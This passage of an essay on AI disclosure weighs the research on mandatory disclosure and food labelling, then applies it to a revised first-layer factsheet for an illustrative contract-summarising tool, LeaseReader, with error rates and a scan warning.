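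Buyers of this kind strengthen the case for disclosure, but they make the nutrition label a worse model for it. A biscuit maker that buys flour by the tonne asks for a detailed specification instead of relying on a nutrition panel. It can also test a sample and write the result into a contract. Kuehnert and colleagues similarly recommend backing up AI factsheets with independent audits, trial runs and testing. They also suggest that governments share their experiences as buyers with one another.

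A hospital needs a full technical document for an AI tool and the right to test the tool. A short label is for the people who will use the tool or be affected by its results.

### Does mandatory disclosure fail in general?

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure usually fails to help ordinary people with complex, unfamiliar decisions, such as taking out a mortgage or agreeing to surgery. It works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them well, and people read, understand and use them. Disclosures tend to be too long, and there are too many of them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that simplifying them doesn't help much because the decisions themselves are complicated. Lawmakers still choose disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people, and it can take the place of rules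 that would protect people better.

Much of this applies to AI. The objection about quantity is easy to check with invented numbers. Suppose someone uses 15 AI tools, and each factsheet changes seven times a year. If a first layer takes one minute to read, she spends

15 × 7 × 1 = 105 minutes a year

A person who also reads a 30-minute second layer each time spends more than 52 hours. It is therefore reasonable to expect people to read short first layers, but not full factsheets.

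LeaseReader's original summary illustrates the objection to simplifying, since "1 in 12" is short and true but misleads anyone with a scan. Harrow Lane can fix most of the problem here by giving two numbers instead of one, but it would be much harder to fix for a chatbot with thousands of uses. The argument for simplifying is also weaker for professional buyers, who can ask for more detail and pay someone to read it.

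Ben-Shahar and Schneider are most convincing about people who can't refuse. If hiring software makes more mistakes with applicants who have strong accents, telling them so does little for those who need the job. Requiring the software to work equally well for them, or requiring a person to check its decisions, would protect them better.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had already given a more hopeful answer in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They compared a range of disclosure policies and concluded that these work when the information becomes part of what people already do. Users have to get it when and where they make a decision, in a form they can act on. Companies then have to notice and respond to the changed behaviour. In Los Angeles, for example, restaurants display a hygiene grade at the entrance, so people see it before they sit down.

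Economists once credited those grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues showed that better data did not support this result. A large salmonella outbreak had pushed up admissions before the grades began, and nearby counties that had not changed their grading saw a similar fall. The grades are still a good example of placement, but their health benefit is unproven.

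A warning that appears when a tenant uploads a scan is promising by Fung, Graham and Weil's standard. She gets it while she can still act on it, and Harrow Lane can see how many people stop or find a typed copy. A record in a government repository meets the standard for a journalist, but not for a tenant who has just received a letter about her rent.

George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman take a position between these two in *Disclosure* (2014), a review of the psychology. They accept that limited attention and wishful thinking can weaken or even reverse disclosure's effect on readers. But they find that it often changes the behavior of companies that must disclose, partly because those companies overestimate how closely people are looking. The change can also be for the worse. For example, an adviser who has admitted a conflict of interest may feel freer to give biased advice.

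Trans fat fits this account well. The evidence for AI is less encouraging so far, because suppliers who expected the public to see their forms responded partly by writing advertisements. Harrow Lane might also decide that it no longer needs to fix scans once it has warned people about them. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI developers behave like this. Independent checks would deal with the advertising, and a limit on the error rate would deal with the failure to fix scans.

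On the whole, Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right that a factsheet shouldn't be the main protection where mistakes are serious and people have no choice. Their case against a single well-timed warning is much weaker, because such a warning costs little to provide and takes a few seconds to read.

### A revised first layer for LeaseReader

The table shows LeaseReader's first layer rewritten to follow these findings. A change counts as supported if the evidence from food labels is solid and there is good reason to think the cause of the effect also operates in AI. Otherwise it counts as conjectural.

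| Line | Original | Revised | Reason for the change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarises home rental contracts in English and flags clauses on deposits, repairs and notice. | Summarises English home rental contracts. Tested only on clauses about deposits, repairs and notice. | A good mark on one attribute can make the whole product look good. | Conjectural |
| Errors | Misses about 1 such clause in 12. | Out of 100 such clauses, it misses 5 in typed contracts and 22 in scans. | Few people open the second layer, and many make mistakes when they have to calculate. | Supported |
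| Warning, shown only when a user uploads a scan | None | This is a scan. Upload a typed copy or ask someone to check it. | People rarely look for information, so it should appear when they need it. | Conjectural |
| Purpose | For tenants checking a contract before they sign. Not for commercial property. No substitute for a lawyer. | For tenants, before signing. Not for commercial property. May miss handwritten changes. | Labels have more effect when they tell people something new. | Conjectural |
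| Source | Made by Harrow Lane on a language model from another company. | Made by Harrow Lane. Report mistakes here. | Members of the public asked for a contact in the first layer. | Conjectural |
| Test | None | Tested by Harrow Lane, October 2026. | What people remember goes out of date when the product changes. | Conjectural |

The start screen grows by only a few words because people with typed contracts don't see the scan warning. AI research provides some direct support for keeping the screen short, since people wrote better emails in less time with a short card than with a full report.

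Only the change to the error line is marked as supported, and that support is for understanding, not action. A tenant who sees "22 in scans" is more likely to know the risk than one who has to open a link to find it, but she still might not get a second opinion. The scan warning is meant to encourage her to get one. It may well be the most useful line, but tenants could also learn to dismiss it as they dismiss cookie notices.

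The line about testing is the easiest to challenge. American patients in Zhu's experiment cared little whether a device's accuracy figure came from the developer or from outside data, so many tenants may ignore the line. The professionals whom Fischer and colleagues interviewed cared more about who stood behind a label, but disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves. The six-word line might still be worth including, because a journalist can use the date to ask why the company hasn't tested the latest version.

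The revised box has no overall grade. Harrow Lane could add one if an independent tester compared LeaseReader with rival tools on the same contracts, but a grade the company gave itself would be more like a manufacturer's health claim than a Nutri-Score. The box also leaves out the name of the underlying model, which now appears only in the second layer. That might be a mistake if a fault in a particular model were widely reported and tenants wanted to know whether LeaseReader used it.
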